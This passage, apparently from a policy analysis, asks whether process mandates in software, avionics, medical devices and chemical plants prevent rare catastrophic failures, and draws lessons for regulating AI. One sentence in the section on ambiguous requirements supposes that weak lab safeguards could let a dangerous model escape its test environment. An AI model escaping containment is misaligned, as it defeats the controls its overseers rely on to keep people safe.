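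Even in the severe category, most defects were probably less serious than a crash. Harter and colleagues cite a dataset from the software researcher Capers Jones in which crashes made up 3% of defects and other serious functional failures 47%. In another dataset the figures were 6% and 77%. If Harter and colleagues' own data were similar, their result depends mainly on errors such as wrong calculations and lost data. A crash in an inventory system is also far less harmful than the disasters AI laws address.

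The study also models the severity of detected defects, not the number of severe defects that existed. If a team that finds 60 severe defects and 40 minor ones becomes more thorough and records 60 more minor ones, the severe share drops from 60% to 37.5%, although the team has prevented nothing. Harter and colleagues cite earlier research in which the total number of defects falls as maturity rises. If the severe share falls too, the number of severe defects falls faster than the total. This inference is reasonable, but the size of the production effect suggests that something else may have contributed. The model estimates that minor defects in an average project went from 20% of the total to 74%, so their number must have risen unless the total fell by a factor of about 3.7 or more.

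The way defects were classified could be part of the explanation. The contract required the company to fix severe production defects quickly but let it postpone minor ones, which gave it a reason to rate defects as minor. The customer and users also reviewed the ratings, so this incentive may not have had much effect.

Finally, the study covered only one organisation, whose maturity mostly rose with time. Over twenty years its staff presumably also learned a great deal about the system, and their tools improved. The temporary drop to level 2 helps a little to separate maturity from time. Harter and colleagues found no significant effect of team experience, turnover or size, and they argue that studying a single firm kept hiring policies and development methods constant. They expect the broad results to hold elsewhere, which seems plausible for similar business software, but the data can't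 confirm it.

### Hewlett-Packard's programme

Hewlett-Packard's experience appears to suggest the opposite. According to Harter and colleagues, who call the evidence anecdotal, the company aimed to cut both its post-release defect density and its number of critical and serious defects tenfold in five years. After nine years, defect density had fallen by a factor of 6, but the number of critical and serious defects had fallen by a factor of only 2.5.

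The first figure is a density and the second appears to be a count, so they may not be comparable. If they are, the severe share of defects rose by a factor of 6/2.5 = 2.4, for example from a fifth to almost half. But if Hewlett-Packard was shipping 2.4 times as much code by the end, the density of severe defects also fell by a factor of 6 and their share didn't change. A growing technology company could easily have increased its output that much in nine years.

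Taken at face value, the pattern Harter and colleagues found fits the earlier bell-curve model, while Hewlett-Packard's fits the model with a second source of severe failures that the process doesn't affect. Both companies probably ended up with fewer severe defects than they started with. Neither record extends far enough into the tail to show whether the trend continues there.

### Stricter and looser certification of aircraft software

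Aircraft software is more relevant to tail risk, because some of its failures can destroy an aircraft. The avionics standard DO-178B classifies software by the worst effect its failure could have, from Level A (catastrophic) to Level E (no effect), and requires more work when that effect is more severe. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, counts 66 objectives for Level A, 65 for Level B, 57 for Level C and 28 for Level D. At each of these levels, people independent of the development team must meet some of the objectives.

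The main difference between Levels A and B is a demanding kind of test coverage called modified condition/decision coverage. Testers must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. If software raises the landing gear only when the aircraft is airborne and the pilot has moved a lever, they need three tests: one with both conditions true, one with only the first false and one with only the second false. The gear should go up only in the first test.

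A UK programme of checks on military aircraft allowed a comparison of the two levels using static analysis, which examines code without running it. German's *Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learned* (2003) reports no discernible difference between Level A and Level B code in the rate of anomalies, the faults and discrepancies that the analysis found. German and Mooney's *Air vehicle Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learnt* (2001) had reported on the same work. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) cites their result as a sign that the extra coverage does little to help find the serious defects that remain.

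The programming language seemed to matter far more than the certification level. Programs in SPARK, a restricted version of Ada designed for safety-critical work, averaged 4 anomalies per thousand lines. Ada programs averaged 25, and the worst program in C had 500. The programs served different purposes, so the language may not explain all of the gap.

The comparison of levels has a serious problem, because the code may have been analysed before it was tested. *SPARK*, a brochure from Praxis Critical Systems, which sold the SPARK tools, links the result to the C-130J, a Lockheed transport aircraft that the UK bought. It describes the analysis as following certification and reports that analysts found significant safety-critical errors in Level A code. But Daniels (2019), who led one of the teams that analysed the C-130J, disputes the conclusion in *Thorough Test Suite?*, a message to a mailing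 list on system safety. He writes that his team examined the code before anyone had tested it, because of time pressure, and that most of the software hadn't been through the full DO-178B process. If so, the study compared code that was due to receive the extra tests with code that wasn't, and one would expect it to find no difference.

Both accounts could be partly right. Daniels says two firms each analysed about half the software, and the firm in Praxis's account was the other one. But Daniels was directly involved, and his objection is enough to make the result weak evidence about the extra tests.

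Even without that problem, the comparison couldn't show much about tail risk. German reports that only about 1% of the anomalies had safety implications, so the total count could hide a real difference in safety-related anomalies. Levels A and B also share almost all their objectives, so comparing them reveals very little about whether the standard as a whole prevents disasters.

Other evidence on the extra coverage is mixed. In a survey quoted by the National Research Council, 59% of respondents said it rarely revealed errors and 12% said it never did, while 75% considered its cost substantial or nearly prohibitive. Rushby points out that the coverage rule has two less obvious benefits. Testers have to derive the tests from the written requirements, so somebody has to write very detailed requirements, and the tests also expose code that no requirement calls for. A regulator who dropped the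 rule because it revealed few errors might lose both benefits without noticing.

### What the good aviation record depends on

Airliner software had a very good record, at least until the 737 MAX crashes. Rushby thought in 2011 that the software standard DO-178B seemed to work, but nobody knew exactly how well or why. He suspected that other things contributed: investigators look into every accident and incident, a few experienced companies do most of the work, and new generations of aircraft arrive only every 10 or 20 years, so a slow-moving standard can keep up. AI developers release new models every few months, and even the oldest developers have much less experience than an aircraft manufacturer.

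Rushby also roughly estimated how much the procedure contributes. Several software incidents suggested to him a failure rate of around one in 10 million flight hours, or worse, compared with the target of one in a billion. He thought it possible that following Level A leaves up to a 1 in 10,000 chance that the software is imperfect, meaning capable of causing a safety failure, and that the massive testing of complete systems lowers the risk by another factor of 1,000. On these figures, the procedure is very valuable, but much of the safety comes from testing the finished product.

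Certification has done much worse in computer security, where the National Research Council calls it "a dismal failure." Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme, accredited evaluators examine a product's security features and documentation. Microsoft's Windows 2000 passed at the highest level that commercial products usually seek, after an evaluation that took about three years and cost many millions of dollars. For its successor, Windows Server 2003, Microsoft's engineers worked out how attackers might get in and ran static analysis tools on the code. Before it had been certified, Windows Server 2003 had about half Windows 2000's rate of critical vulnerabilities in use.

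The example comes from a committee member who took part in the work at Microsoft. It compares only two products, and the newer one could have been better for other reasons. But a plausible explanation for the difference is that the Common Criteria evaluators concentrated on security features, such as access controls, while attackers look for a weakness anywhere in the product. Microsoft reduced errors in the code, which the evaluators didn't examine in that much detail.

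Microsoft also followed a procedure when it developed Windows Server 2003, so the example doesn't count against procedures in general. That procedure required people to look for ways an attacker could break in and to examine the code itself, which is closer to the open-ended testing in the EU's code of practice than to the record-keeping that makes up most AI rules.

### When nobody can say exactly what the software should do

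The result on ambiguous requirements may be the most relevant one for AI. Harter and colleagues rated projects on a five-point scale, from those where the programmers are themselves the users, or have a working prototype and clear requirements, to those where the requirements are ambiguous, incomplete and changing rapidly. In development, going from process level 1 to level 5 lowered the share of severe defects by about 17 percentage points for projects with clear requirements, but only 4 for those with ambiguous ones. Their explanation is that a disciplined process helps people build what the requirements describe, which is of limited use if the requirements don't describe what the customer needs.

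They found no such difference in production, where higher maturity was associated with a much smaller share of severe defects for both kinds of project. They suggest that by then, quality built in early outweighs the effect of ambiguity. The production data also contain less than a quarter as many defects as the development data, and the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a difference as large as the one in development. The finding is therefore only suggestive.

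Other evidence points to requirements as a weak spot. Jones found that the most severe defects generally came from errors in requirements, while minor ones came mainly from coding and documentation. Rushby writes that essentially all failures of flight software came from flawed requirements and none from programming errors. If that is typical, the worst failures tend to start at the stage where higher maturity may help least. Tests derived from flawed requirements also won't catch the flaws, because software that meets the requirements will pass those tests.

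Many requirements for a general-purpose AI model would score 4 or 5 on the ambiguity scale. A developer may want the model to be helpful without causing serious harm, but nobody can list every request it will receive and the right response to each. Requirements also change as users find new uses for the model.

Machine learning adds a further problem. Under DO-178C, the successor to DO-178B, engineers working at the strictest level must trace every requirement to the code and tests that satisfy it, and every piece of code back to a requirement. Code that traces to no requirement is a fault even if it works. Zietsman (2026) explains in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* that engineers can't do this with a neural network because its behaviour comes from training, and no requirement determines the individual numbers inside it. He cites a European aviation report that calls the link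 between requirements and implementation in machine learning "statistical rather than deterministic". The European aviation standards body EUROCAE has been preparing a separate standard for AI, ED-324, with a target date of December 2026. It relies on defining the conditions in which a system may operate and setting statistical limits on its performance.

Procedures could still help with AI where developers can state what they want. For example, a test environment must not let a model reach the internet, a log must record every action an agent takes, and only certain staff may copy a model's weights. These are fairly clear requirements for ordinary software that is often large and complex, and Harter and colleagues found the greatest benefit in such software. A failure in one of these systems could also contribute to a catastrophe, for instance by letting a dangerous model escape its test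 environment. The evidence applies less well to the model's own behaviour.

Harter and colleagues recommend clarifying requirements as well as improving the process, because each makes the other more useful. For AI, this would support rules requiring developers to define unacceptable behaviour precisely enough to test for it. But such rules would mostly help developers control known failure modes.

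## Medical device recalls before and after design controls

Medical device recalls include more serious failures than the software studies did, and US law began to require design controls in the late 1990s. Serious recalls can be compared before and after that change to test whether the controls prevent them, but any difference may not be due to the controls, because the number of recalls also depends on how many devices are in use, how diligently firms report problems and how strictly officials classify recalls.

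### How the rule came about

Since 1978 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had rules on how firms manufacture, pack, store and install medical devices. The original rules did not cover design, so a firm could follow them and still consistently produce a badly designed ventilator. In January 1990 the FDA published a study of recalls between October 1983 and September 1989. It attributed about 44% of the quality problems that led to these recalls to errors designed into the device, which adequate design controls might have prevented. A later study, of software-related recalls from 1983 to 1991, attributed over 90% of the failures to design errors. Manufacturers had generally not validated the software before routine production.

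In November 1990 Congress gave the FDA the power to regulate the design of medical devices. The agency proposed a rule in 1993 and issued the final version in October 1996 as *Medical Devices; Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP) Final Rule; Quality System Regulation* (1996). The rule took effect in June 1997, but the FDA waited another year to enforce the design requirements for firms that were taking reasonable steps to comply. These requirements apply to all medium-risk and high-risk devices and a few low-risk ones, such as surgeon's gloves and devices automated with software.

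This is a management-based rule, so each manufacturer fills in the details that suit its product.

### Designing an infusion pump

*Medical Device Recalls* (1989), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes the recall of an infusion pump, which delivers fluid into a patient's vein. The pump's software didn't detect when the battery was weakening, so the alarm failed to sound when the fluid container was empty. Air could then have entered the patient's bloodstream.

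Tartal, in *Design Controls*, a set of FDA training slides, goes through the steps a manufacturer has to follow. For a new pump, they would work roughly like this:

1. **Planning.** The firm writes down who is responsible for what, and how groups such as the software and electronics engineers will work together.
2. **Inputs.** It turns users' needs into measurable requirements. If nurses want a portable pump, the firm might require that one person can carry it and that it weighs 5 pounds, give or take 1 pound. It might also require an alarm when the container is empty.
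3. **Outputs.** The engineers produce drawings, specifications and code, and identify the parts that are essential for the pump to work properly.
4. **Review.** Staff examine the design at suitable stages and record any problems. At least one reviewer must not be directly responsible for the stage under review.
5. **Verification.** Tests check that the outputs meet the inputs, for example that the alarm sounds when the container is empty.
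6. **Validation.** The firm tries out early production units in real or simulated use, to check that the pump does what its users need. This step includes validating the software and analysing risks.
7. **Transfer and changes.** The firm makes sure that the factory builds what the engineers designed, and it checks and approves any later change before making it.

The firm keeps the records of all this in a design history file.

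Whether these steps would have caught the faulty alarm depends largely on whether anyone thought about weak batteries. If the requirement is only that the alarm must sound when the container is empty, a tester with a fresh battery will pass the pump. Validation could catch the fault if the trial lasts long enough to drain the battery, and risk analysis could catch it if somebody lists a weak battery as a hazard. Any competent firm would probably list it now, but the equivalent hazard in a new kind of device might not be on anyone's list.

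The FDA replaced this rule in February 2026. FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* (2026) takes its main requirements from an international standard, ISO 13485. According to NSF's *FDA QMSR* (2026), the old rule spelled out its requirements directly, whereas the new one refers to the standard and adds a few FDA provisions. The law firm Jones Day's *FDA's Final Device Manufacturing Rule* (2024) says the requirements for an effective quality system haven't fundamentally changed. The FDA also switched to a new inspection process on the same day, so if inspectors start finding more or fewer problems, it will be hard to tell whether the firms or the inspections have changed.

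### What the FDA expected

The 1996 rule came with a forecast by the Eastern Research Group, a consultancy. Firms had reported an average of 359 recalls a year from 1988 to 1991, and the FDA attributed 30% of these to inadequate design controls. The consultants gave a panel of engineers and regulatory specialists a random sample of 100 design-related recalls and asked whether design controls could have prevented them. The panel's answers implied that proper controls would have prevented about 73%. For medium- and high-risk devices, that meant 67 fewer recalls a year, or about 19% of all recalls.

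The FDA's database of incident reports had no code for design problems, so the consultants applied their percentages for recalls to deaths and injuries. They assumed that design caused 30% of device-related deaths and injuries and that controls would prevent 73% of those. On this basis, the FDA predicted that the rule would prevent 36 to 44 deaths and 484 to 677 serious injuries a year. Complying would cost the industry about $82 million a year.

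The 44% figure is better known than this forecast. It reflects analysts' judgements about what caused past recalls, though Tartal's slides still present it as the share of recalls that "may have been prevented by adequate design controls". Nobody measured how many recalls design controls prevent.

FDA analysts read each manufacturer's account of what had gone wrong and usually assigned the problem to one of nine causes. According to GAO, they classified it as a design problem if the device met its approved specifications but still didn't perform as intended, and manufacturing, materials and misuse weren't to blame. A fault that no reviewer could have foreseen would therefore count as a design problem. GAO cautioned that its data included no assessment of how consistently the analysts used their codes.

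Even if the analysts classified every recall correctly, 44% is only the share of recalls that design controls could have affected. Controls would prevent about a third of all recalls if they caught 73% of design faults, but only about 4% if they caught a tenth. The panel's opinion is weak evidence for the higher figure because its members already knew what had gone wrong. Once people know that a weak battery silenced an alarm, it seems obvious that reviewers would have checked the battery.

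The design share of recalls also fell before the rule, from 44% in 1983–1989 to 30% in 1988–1991. In 2008 and 2009, device design and software design together accounted for 26% of recalls, according to GAO's *Medical Devices* (2011). Most of the decline from 44% to 26% came before the rule, so comparing only those two figures could overstate the rule's effect.

Design and software account for about 26% of all 3,337 recalls in fiscal 2010–2012. FDA's *Medical Device Recall Report FY2003 to FY2012* gives 36%, which seems to show the share rising again, but that percentage leaves out recalls, such as those due to employee error, that didn't fit into one of five broad groups of causes. Design and software were still the largest group of causes more than a decade after the rule took effect.

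### Counting recalls

GAO counted 1,635 recalls in fiscal 1983–1988, of which 48 were Class I, the most serious kind. The FDA's database had 3,127 for the same period, including 82 in Class I, because the agency recorded each model separately. When one firm recalled 110 models of a catheter on the same day for the same problem, the FDA recorded 110 recalls and GAO counted one. In its later report, the FDA counted recall events, which cover two or three products on average, so GAO's figures are the right ones to compare with it.

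| Period | Recalls per year | Class I recalls per year | Class I share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 1983–1988 | 273 | 8 | 2.9% |
| 2005–2009 | 702 | 26 | 3.7% |
| Fiscal 2010–2012 | 1,112 | 52 | 4.7% |
| Fiscal 2020–2024 | 787 | 70 | 8.9% |

The figures for 2020–2024 come from GAO's *Medical Device Recalls* (2025), which found 3,934 recalls in total and 350 in Class I.

The result of any before-and-after comparison depends heavily on the years chosen. Between fiscal 2003 and 2012, recalls rose from 604 to 1,190, and Class I recalls, the most serious kind, rose eightfold, from 7 to 57. But 2003 was an unusually low year for Class I recalls. There were 24 in 2004, and the 2012 count was less than two and a half times that. Judging by 2003 alone, one could have concluded that Class I recalls were no more common than in the 1980s.

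A Class I recall is a better measure of serious harm than a severe software defect in the studies above. From 2003 to 2012, firms reported deaths in connection with 25% of Class I recalls, compared with 1% of a matched group of Class II recalls, the middle category. But Class I recalls differ enormously in scale. GAO's list from the 1980s includes five radiation therapy machines whose software could give patients fatal overdoses, and 26,000 heart valves. More recently, the FDA received over 500 reports of deaths in connection with one recall of breathing machines for people with sleep apnea, though the machines didn't necessarily cause all of those deaths. Counting recalls gives each one the same weight, even though one like this could matter more than dozens of others.

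### Why the numbers rose

The device market has grown a great deal since the 1980s, and more devices will produce more recalls even if each device is just as safe. It is hard to say how much of the rise in recalls since then is due to growth, because GAO reported types of device in 1989 (more than 1,700) and distinct devices in 2025 (more than 190,000). Growth explains little of the recent rise in Class I recalls, since the number of distinct devices has increased by only about 9% since 2016.

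Better reporting probably explains more of the increase in recalls. In the 1980s firms didn't have to tell the FDA about recalls, and some quietly took products back. They now have to report within ten working days if they correct or remove a device to reduce a risk to health. Firms that inspectors cited for failing to report properly went on to report many more recalls. Those firms account for over half of the increase between 2003 and 2012.

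Regulatory campaigns had a similar effect. After public meetings and press coverage about radiation exposure in 2010, recalls of radiology devices rose from just over 100 a year to about 250. The FDA calculates that, excluding radiology devices and the firms cited for poor reporting, recalls rose from 530 to 671, an increase of 27% instead of 97%.

That calculation may remove too much by leaving out the firms with reporting violations. Inspectors also cited 97% of these firms for problems with their quality systems, so some of them may have reported more recalls because their products really were worse.

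More software explains less of the growth in recalls than one might expect. Recalls caused by software made up 18% of the total in 2008 and about 16% in 2012, so they didn't grow faster than other recalls. Among the 58 Class I recalls in 2008 and 2009, GAO found only one that the FDA attributed to software design. The most common cause, with 17 recalls, was a failure to control the manufacturing process, which a mandate on design could do little to prevent. Device design was the next most common, with 12.

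None of this fully explains why the Class I share tripled between the 1980s and 2020–2024. If firms had only become more honest, the share would probably have fallen, because serious recalls are harder to hide and most of the added recalls would have been minor. Either serious failures became more common relative to minor ones, or officials became more willing to put a recall in Class I. Some evidence supports the second explanation. The FDA adopted new classification policies for defibrillators, infusion pumps, ventilators and some catheters. It also targeted a few product areas with recurring problems, and those areas accounted for 80% of the rise in Class I recalls between 2009 and 2012.

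The divergence has continued. Class I recalls rose by 232% between 2020 and 2025, according to an FDA official quoted by Craven (2026), in *MedCon*. She said the reasons varied. The FDA's public list of the most serious cases had 111 entries for 2025, but that number includes early alerts about potential high-risk recalls, so it isn't comparable with older counts of Class I recalls.

Total device recalls, by contrast, fell by 8% in 2025, according to the claims company Sedgwick (Claims Journal, 2026). They fell again in the first quarter of 2026, from 252 to 219, the trade magazine 24x7 reports.

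If something else is making devices more dangerous, the routine-only hypothesis roughly predicts fewer recalls overall but more of the most serious ones. Stricter classification would produce the same pattern without any change in the devices, as would firms reporting dangerous problems sooner, before the FDA found them.

It's also unclear whether the FDA should want the number of recalls to go up or down. In 1996 it predicted that its rule would lead to fewer recalls. In its report on 2003–2012, it described the larger number of recalls as a benefit to public health. Both positions are reasonable, because a recall means a firm sold a faulty product and also that somebody caught the fault. But the FDA could read either a rise or a fall as a success, which makes the number a poor test of the rule.

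### Inspections and incident reports

A process mandate also depends on inspectors being able to tell which firms follow it well. Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017), in *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, tested whether FDA inspection results predict later recalls. Their data covered 4,767 inspections and 2,863 recalls at 2,244 plants over seven years, according to a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS (*Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations*, 2017). The researchers estimated each plant's recall hazard, its rate of recalls at a given time, controlling for factors such as earlier recalls and number of products.

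Inspection results predicted recalls. Plants where the investigator saw no need for action had a lower recall hazard than plants that faced official action. But the results became less reliable as the same investigator returned to a plant. For the same inspection result, the recall hazard was 21% higher after an investigator's second visit than after the first, and 57% higher after the third.

One of the researchers, Enno Siemsen, suggested that managers and investigators become familiar with each other and the plant relaxes its standards. The FDA may also send investigators back to plants it is already worried about, but that is probably not the whole explanation, because the effect remained when Ball and colleagues looked only at routine inspections. The recall hazard was also lower, rather than higher, when an investigator returned after a colleague had done the previous inspection.

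A third possibility is that investigators who know a plant well find faults that a newcomer would miss, leading the plant to make extra recalls that would be beneficial.

According to an estimate in the press release, never sending the same investigator twice would prevent about 100 recalls a year, or 20%, for $800,000 in additional travel. The estimate comes from the statistical model, and nobody has tried the policy. The estimate for third visits also rests on only 171 inspections. Still, rotation is worth considering for outside audits of AI developers because it is cheap and would bring in people less likely to share the previous investigator's blind spots.

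*Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* provides evidence mostly about moderate failures and little about the most serious recalls. Its online appendix shows that the data included only 80 Class I recalls. Ball and colleagues repeated their analysis on Class II recalls alone and got nearly the same results. The appendix has no separate analysis of Class I recalls, and 80 would be too few for a precise one.

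Incident reports are the other main way a regulator learns about problems. Since December 1984, device makers have had to tell the FDA when a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could. Congress hoped these reports would give early warning. But GAO found in 1989 that, among recalls in the following years, the FDA had received such a report for only about half of the Class I recalls, and 22% of all recalls, by the time it assessed the danger.

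Some reports may be missing because a firm found the fault before it hurt anyone. But the low figures suggest that AI regulators shouldn't expect incident reports to reveal most serious faults in time.

### Software and AI-enabled devices

The difference between verification and validation is especially important for software. Radiation therapy machines had more recalls between 2003 and 2012 than any other type of device, mostly because of software. More than two-thirds of the software recalls involved dose calculation, the user interface, or the connection between the treatment planning and delivery systems. A machine can meet its own specification and still fail when it receives data from another system or when a tired operator misreads the screen. Such faults are more likely to show up when people test the machine in realistic conditions.

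The same applies to a device that uses AI to read scans. Verification might show that it reaches the required accuracy on test images. Clinical validation would test it on patients and scanners like those in the hospitals that will use it, where it could do much worse. The recall statistics can't show how often this happens, because the FDA's list of causes for 2010–2012 has no category for AI. A fault in a trained model could fall under software design, device design or another category.

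Validation is also easier for a scan reader than for a general-purpose AI model, because the scan reader has an intended use and the developer knows roughly what realistic conditions are.

### What is missing without a comparison group

If the FDA's forecast was exactly right and design controls prevented 19% of recalls, there would have been about 1,460 recalls in fiscal 2012 without them, instead of 1,190. Nobody could see that difference in the record, because recalls nearly doubled in ten years, largely for other reasons. Class I recalls are even less informative. They varied between 5 and 15 a year in 1983–1988, when no rule on design existed, and a 19% reduction from an average of 8 would have removed only one or two a year.

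It is also hard to separate the periods before and after the rule. Some firms adopted similar international standards before the US rule took effect because they wanted to sell in Europe. Other products stayed on the market long after it took effect. In 2012, about a tenth of recalls still involved devices that had been on sale for more than 15 years and so predated the rule.

Comparing devices that face different rules can be misleading. According to GAO, devices that had passed the FDA's strictest premarket review accounted for 22% of Class I recalls between 2005 and 2009, but only 8% of all recalls. The FDA reserves this review for devices such as pacemakers and heart valves, which can kill patients when they fail, and that is a more plausible explanation than strict review making serious failures more likely. AI regulators will have the same problem if they apply their strictest procedures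 to the most capable models.

The recall record shows that design controls have not come close to eliminating dangerous design faults. In fiscal 2010–2012 the FDA linked Class I recalls to 703 violations of the design rules. These made up 65% of the violations it listed most often for such recalls, compared with 31% for Class II. The figures should be treated with some caution, because there were only 156 Class I recalls in those years and a few of them may account for many of the violations. Officials also identify violations after a device has failed, when it is easy to conclude that the firm's design process was inadequate. But if the firms did break the rules, many of the dangerous faults may reflect poor compliance, and better enforcement could prevent some of them.

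Most low-risk devices were exempt from the rule, so a better test might be to check whether design-related recalls fell more among covered devices than among exempt ones after 1998. This would remove part of the problem, because changes in reporting would have affected both groups. However, low-risk devices had only about 15 design-related recalls a year before the rule, and few of them could cause a disaster, so the comparison could at best detect an effect on ordinary failures.

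Regulators can plan for such comparisons by introducing a mandate in stages. The EU's duties for high-risk AI will apply to listed sensitive uses eight months before they apply to AI in regulated products. If someone starts counting incidents the same way for both groups before the first deadline, researchers might detect an effect on frequent failures during those eight months, though not on rare ones.

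## Accident records in chemical plants and other regulated industries

The FDA's design rule covers every kind of device fault, but the US rules on process safety target rare major accidents. Process safety means preventing leaks, fires and explosions at sites that handle dangerous chemicals, rather than everyday injuries such as falls and cuts. Chemical plants record both kinds of accident, so researchers can check whether plants that do well at preventing one kind also do well at preventing the other.

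### Rules written for major accidents

After disasters at chemical plants in Flixborough, England, in 1974 and Seveso, Italy, in 1976, regulators at first tightened the technical controls on particular processes, but catastrophes kept happening. "Linking OII and RMP*Info Data" (Elliott, Kleindorfer and colleagues, 2007) describes how regulators and companies then came to believe that weak management lies behind most major accidents, so a plant needs a safety management system as well as sound engineering.

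In 1990 the US Congress told two agencies to write rules on chemical accidents. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued its Process Safety Management standard in 1992. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) followed in 1996 with the Risk Management Program, which covers any site that holds more than a set quantity of any of 140 toxic or flammable substances.

EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), a proposal to relax parts of the programme, describes what operators must do. They must work out the worst possible release, review the site's recent accidents, run a prevention programme, plan for emergencies and send the agency a summary. Sites in the strictest tier, which closely follows OSHA's standard, must also manage changes to their processes, review safety before starting up new equipment, and issue permits for hot work such as welding. These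 rules are management-based, since operators find their own hazards and choose most of the controls.

A site can qualify for the lightest tier of regulation only if its worst-case release would not reach a school, hospital or other public place, and it has had no accident with offsite effects in the past five years. The EU's threshold for AI models, 10^25 computing operations, is a much rougher guide to the worst case.

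### Accident rates since the rules

When the two agencies introduced these rules, forecasters expected significantly fewer accidents. Elliott and colleagues wrote in 2007 that the available data didn't appear to show a drop, either in the United States or abroad. Many practitioners still believed that effective management is the key to prevention, but that the rules had failed to make companies adopt effective systems.

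They may be right, but their explanation is hard to test. Unless somebody defines in advance what counts as an effective system, critics can say after any accident that the plant's system was ineffective. The FDA's inspectors had the same problem when they looked for violations of the design rule after a device had failed.

Later figures look better. Elliott and colleagues mention a follow-up study that compared the reports plants filed in 1999–2000 with those from 2004–2005 and found significant decreases in injury rates from chemical accidents. The EPA counted 147 reportable accidents at 12,396 sites in 2014 and 81 at 11,510 sites in 2023. The rate fell 41%, from 1.19 to 0.70 accidents per 100 sites.

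The EPA concludes from the decline that many sites already had successful prevention programmes. Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on Risk Management Programs* (2026) disputes this, citing 335 accidents between 2014 and 2023, about 33 a year, that affected people or property outside the site.

Neither figure shows what the rules achieved. The core requirements had been in force for well over a decade by 2014, so something else may explain the decline. There is also no group of similar plants without the rules, so nobody knows how many accidents there would have been otherwise, and the total of 335 doesn't show that the rules failed either. That total is also weak evidence about tail risk, because it includes both accidents that killed people and ones in which neighbours had to stay indoors.

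### New Jersey's safer technology rule

We can conclude little from these records, as the EPA's treatment of one requirement shows. New Jersey requires chemical plants to consider safer technology, such as using less of a dangerous substance or replacing it with a milder one. The EPA adopted a similar requirement for some industries in 2017 but withdrew it in 2019, partly because places with such rules didn't have lower accident rates than the country as a whole.

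In 2022 the agency decided that this comparison meant very little, because New Jersey had only zero to two accidents a year in the relevant industries. It brought the duty back in 2024, relying on accident investigators, case studies and its own technical judgement. In February 2026 it proposed to remove the duty for existing plants again, arguing that the data didn't show it would prevent accidents. The New Jersey record contained too few accidents to support either side, and the main change between these decisions was which side had to prove its case.

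The theoretical argument for this requirement is stronger than for most process rules. A plant that stores less poison has a smaller worst case whatever causes the release, even if nobody thought of the cause. A cap on patch size has a similar effect in the forest model. The requirement is also expensive. The 2024 rule would have made some plants carry out at least one safer measure, or an equally protective combination, and the EPA estimates that this would cost about $169 million a year.

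### Do safe workplaces have fewer major accidents?

Many safety professionals think the same safety culture prevents both sprained ankles and explosions. If so, injury rates would be a useful proxy for the risk of major accidents, because plants have plenty of injuries to count. Others think companies manage the two separately. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins, whom Elliott and colleagues quote, argued that firms attend to whatever is measured and neglect the rest, so focusing on injuries can make them complacent about major hazards.

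Some evidence suggests that good management reduces everyday injuries. One corporate safety director helped develop a survey of how well plants managed safety, and scores at 12 plants correlated strongly with their injury rates over three years. But major accidents are too rare for a study of 12 plants to show whether good management reduces them too.

Elliott and colleagues used a much larger sample of 1,086 plants for the years 1996 to 2000. They matched names and addresses to link the accident histories that plants had sent to the EPA with the injury and illness rates that OSHA had collected. The plants averaged 3.4 injuries or illnesses a year per 100 full-time workers.

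The study covered two kinds of major accident. At 95 plants, a chemical accident had injured somebody. At 53, an accident had caused a death, at least $100,000 of property damage, environmental damage, or an order to evacuate or stay indoors. These 53 plants had injury rates 24% lower than the rest (2.62 against 3.46, p = 0.04). The 95 plants where an accident had injured somebody had rates 2% lower than the rest.

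Taken literally, this would mean that workplaces with fewer injuries are more likely to have a damaging chemical accident. But the plants do very different work. Poultry processors have many injuries and few dangerous chemicals, while petrochemical plants have fewer injuries and far more that can explode. To allow for this, Elliott and colleagues gave every plant a hazard score, which adds up

log₂(largest quantity on site / reporting threshold)

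over all its regulated chemicals. Each doubling of the quantity of one chemical adds a point. The thresholds are lower for more dangerous substances, so a small stock of something very toxic can score as high as a large stock of something milder.

After adjustment for the hazard score, neither association was statistically significant (p = 0.14 for accidents with injuries and 0.09 for the more damaging ones). Plants with more than 10 injuries per 100 workers a year seemed somewhat more likely to have a chemical accident that hurt people, but that could easily be chance. Neither food processors nor chemical manufacturers showed a clear association when analyzed separately.

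Elliott and colleagues found no support for the hypothesis that a low injury rate is sufficient for a low risk of major accidents. They found limited support, from the plants with very high injury rates, for the hypothesis that a low injury rate is necessary but not sufficient.

This was a weak test, because only 53 plants had the more damaging accidents. If the half of plants with more injuries really were 50% more likely to have such an accident, about 32 of the 53 would be in that half, and a simple statistical test would detect the difference less than a third of the time. The study makes a very strong relationship between injuries and these accidents unlikely, but not a moderate one.

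All 1,086 plants came under the same mandatory EPA programme, so the comparison can't show whether the programme prevented accidents. It does suggest that a regulator or an insurer shouldn't use injury rates to judge which plants are likely to explode.

### Texas City

BP made roughly this mistake. In March 2005, workers restarting a unit at its Texas City refinery overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid spilled out of a vent and ignited, and the explosion killed 15 people and injured more than 170.

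An independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, later reviewed safety at BP's American refineries. Elliott and colleagues quote its conclusion that BP had emphasised personal safety in the preceding years and significantly improved it, but had not emphasised process safety. The company took its falling injury rates as a sign that process safety was acceptable too, which the panel said helped create "a false sense of confidence".

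Personal safety did improve. Training people to wear harnesses and hold handrails prevents injuries, but it has no effect on whether an alarm works on a tower that workers rarely overfill. Federal accident investigators also blamed cost-cutting, a failure to invest, and pressure from senior executives to keep up production, none of which would necessarily show up in an injury rate.

It is harder to say whether BP's attention to injuries made the explosion more likely (the backfire hypothesis) or merely failed to prevent it. The injury figures did harm if managers would otherwise have looked for a better indicator of process safety, but they probably made little difference if managers would not have looked for one anyway.

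The refinery had been subject to OSHA's process safety standard for more than a decade, so a process mandate doesn't rule out the kind of accident it targets. One refinery's record isn't enough to tell how many such accidents the mandate prevented elsewhere, and many refineries with falling injury rates had no explosion.

### An industry code that may have worked

The most encouraging evidence on serious accidents comes from Responsible Care, a code of conduct that the main US chemical industry association launched in 1988, four years after a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Membership in the association, now called the American Chemistry Council, is voluntary, but members have to follow the code.

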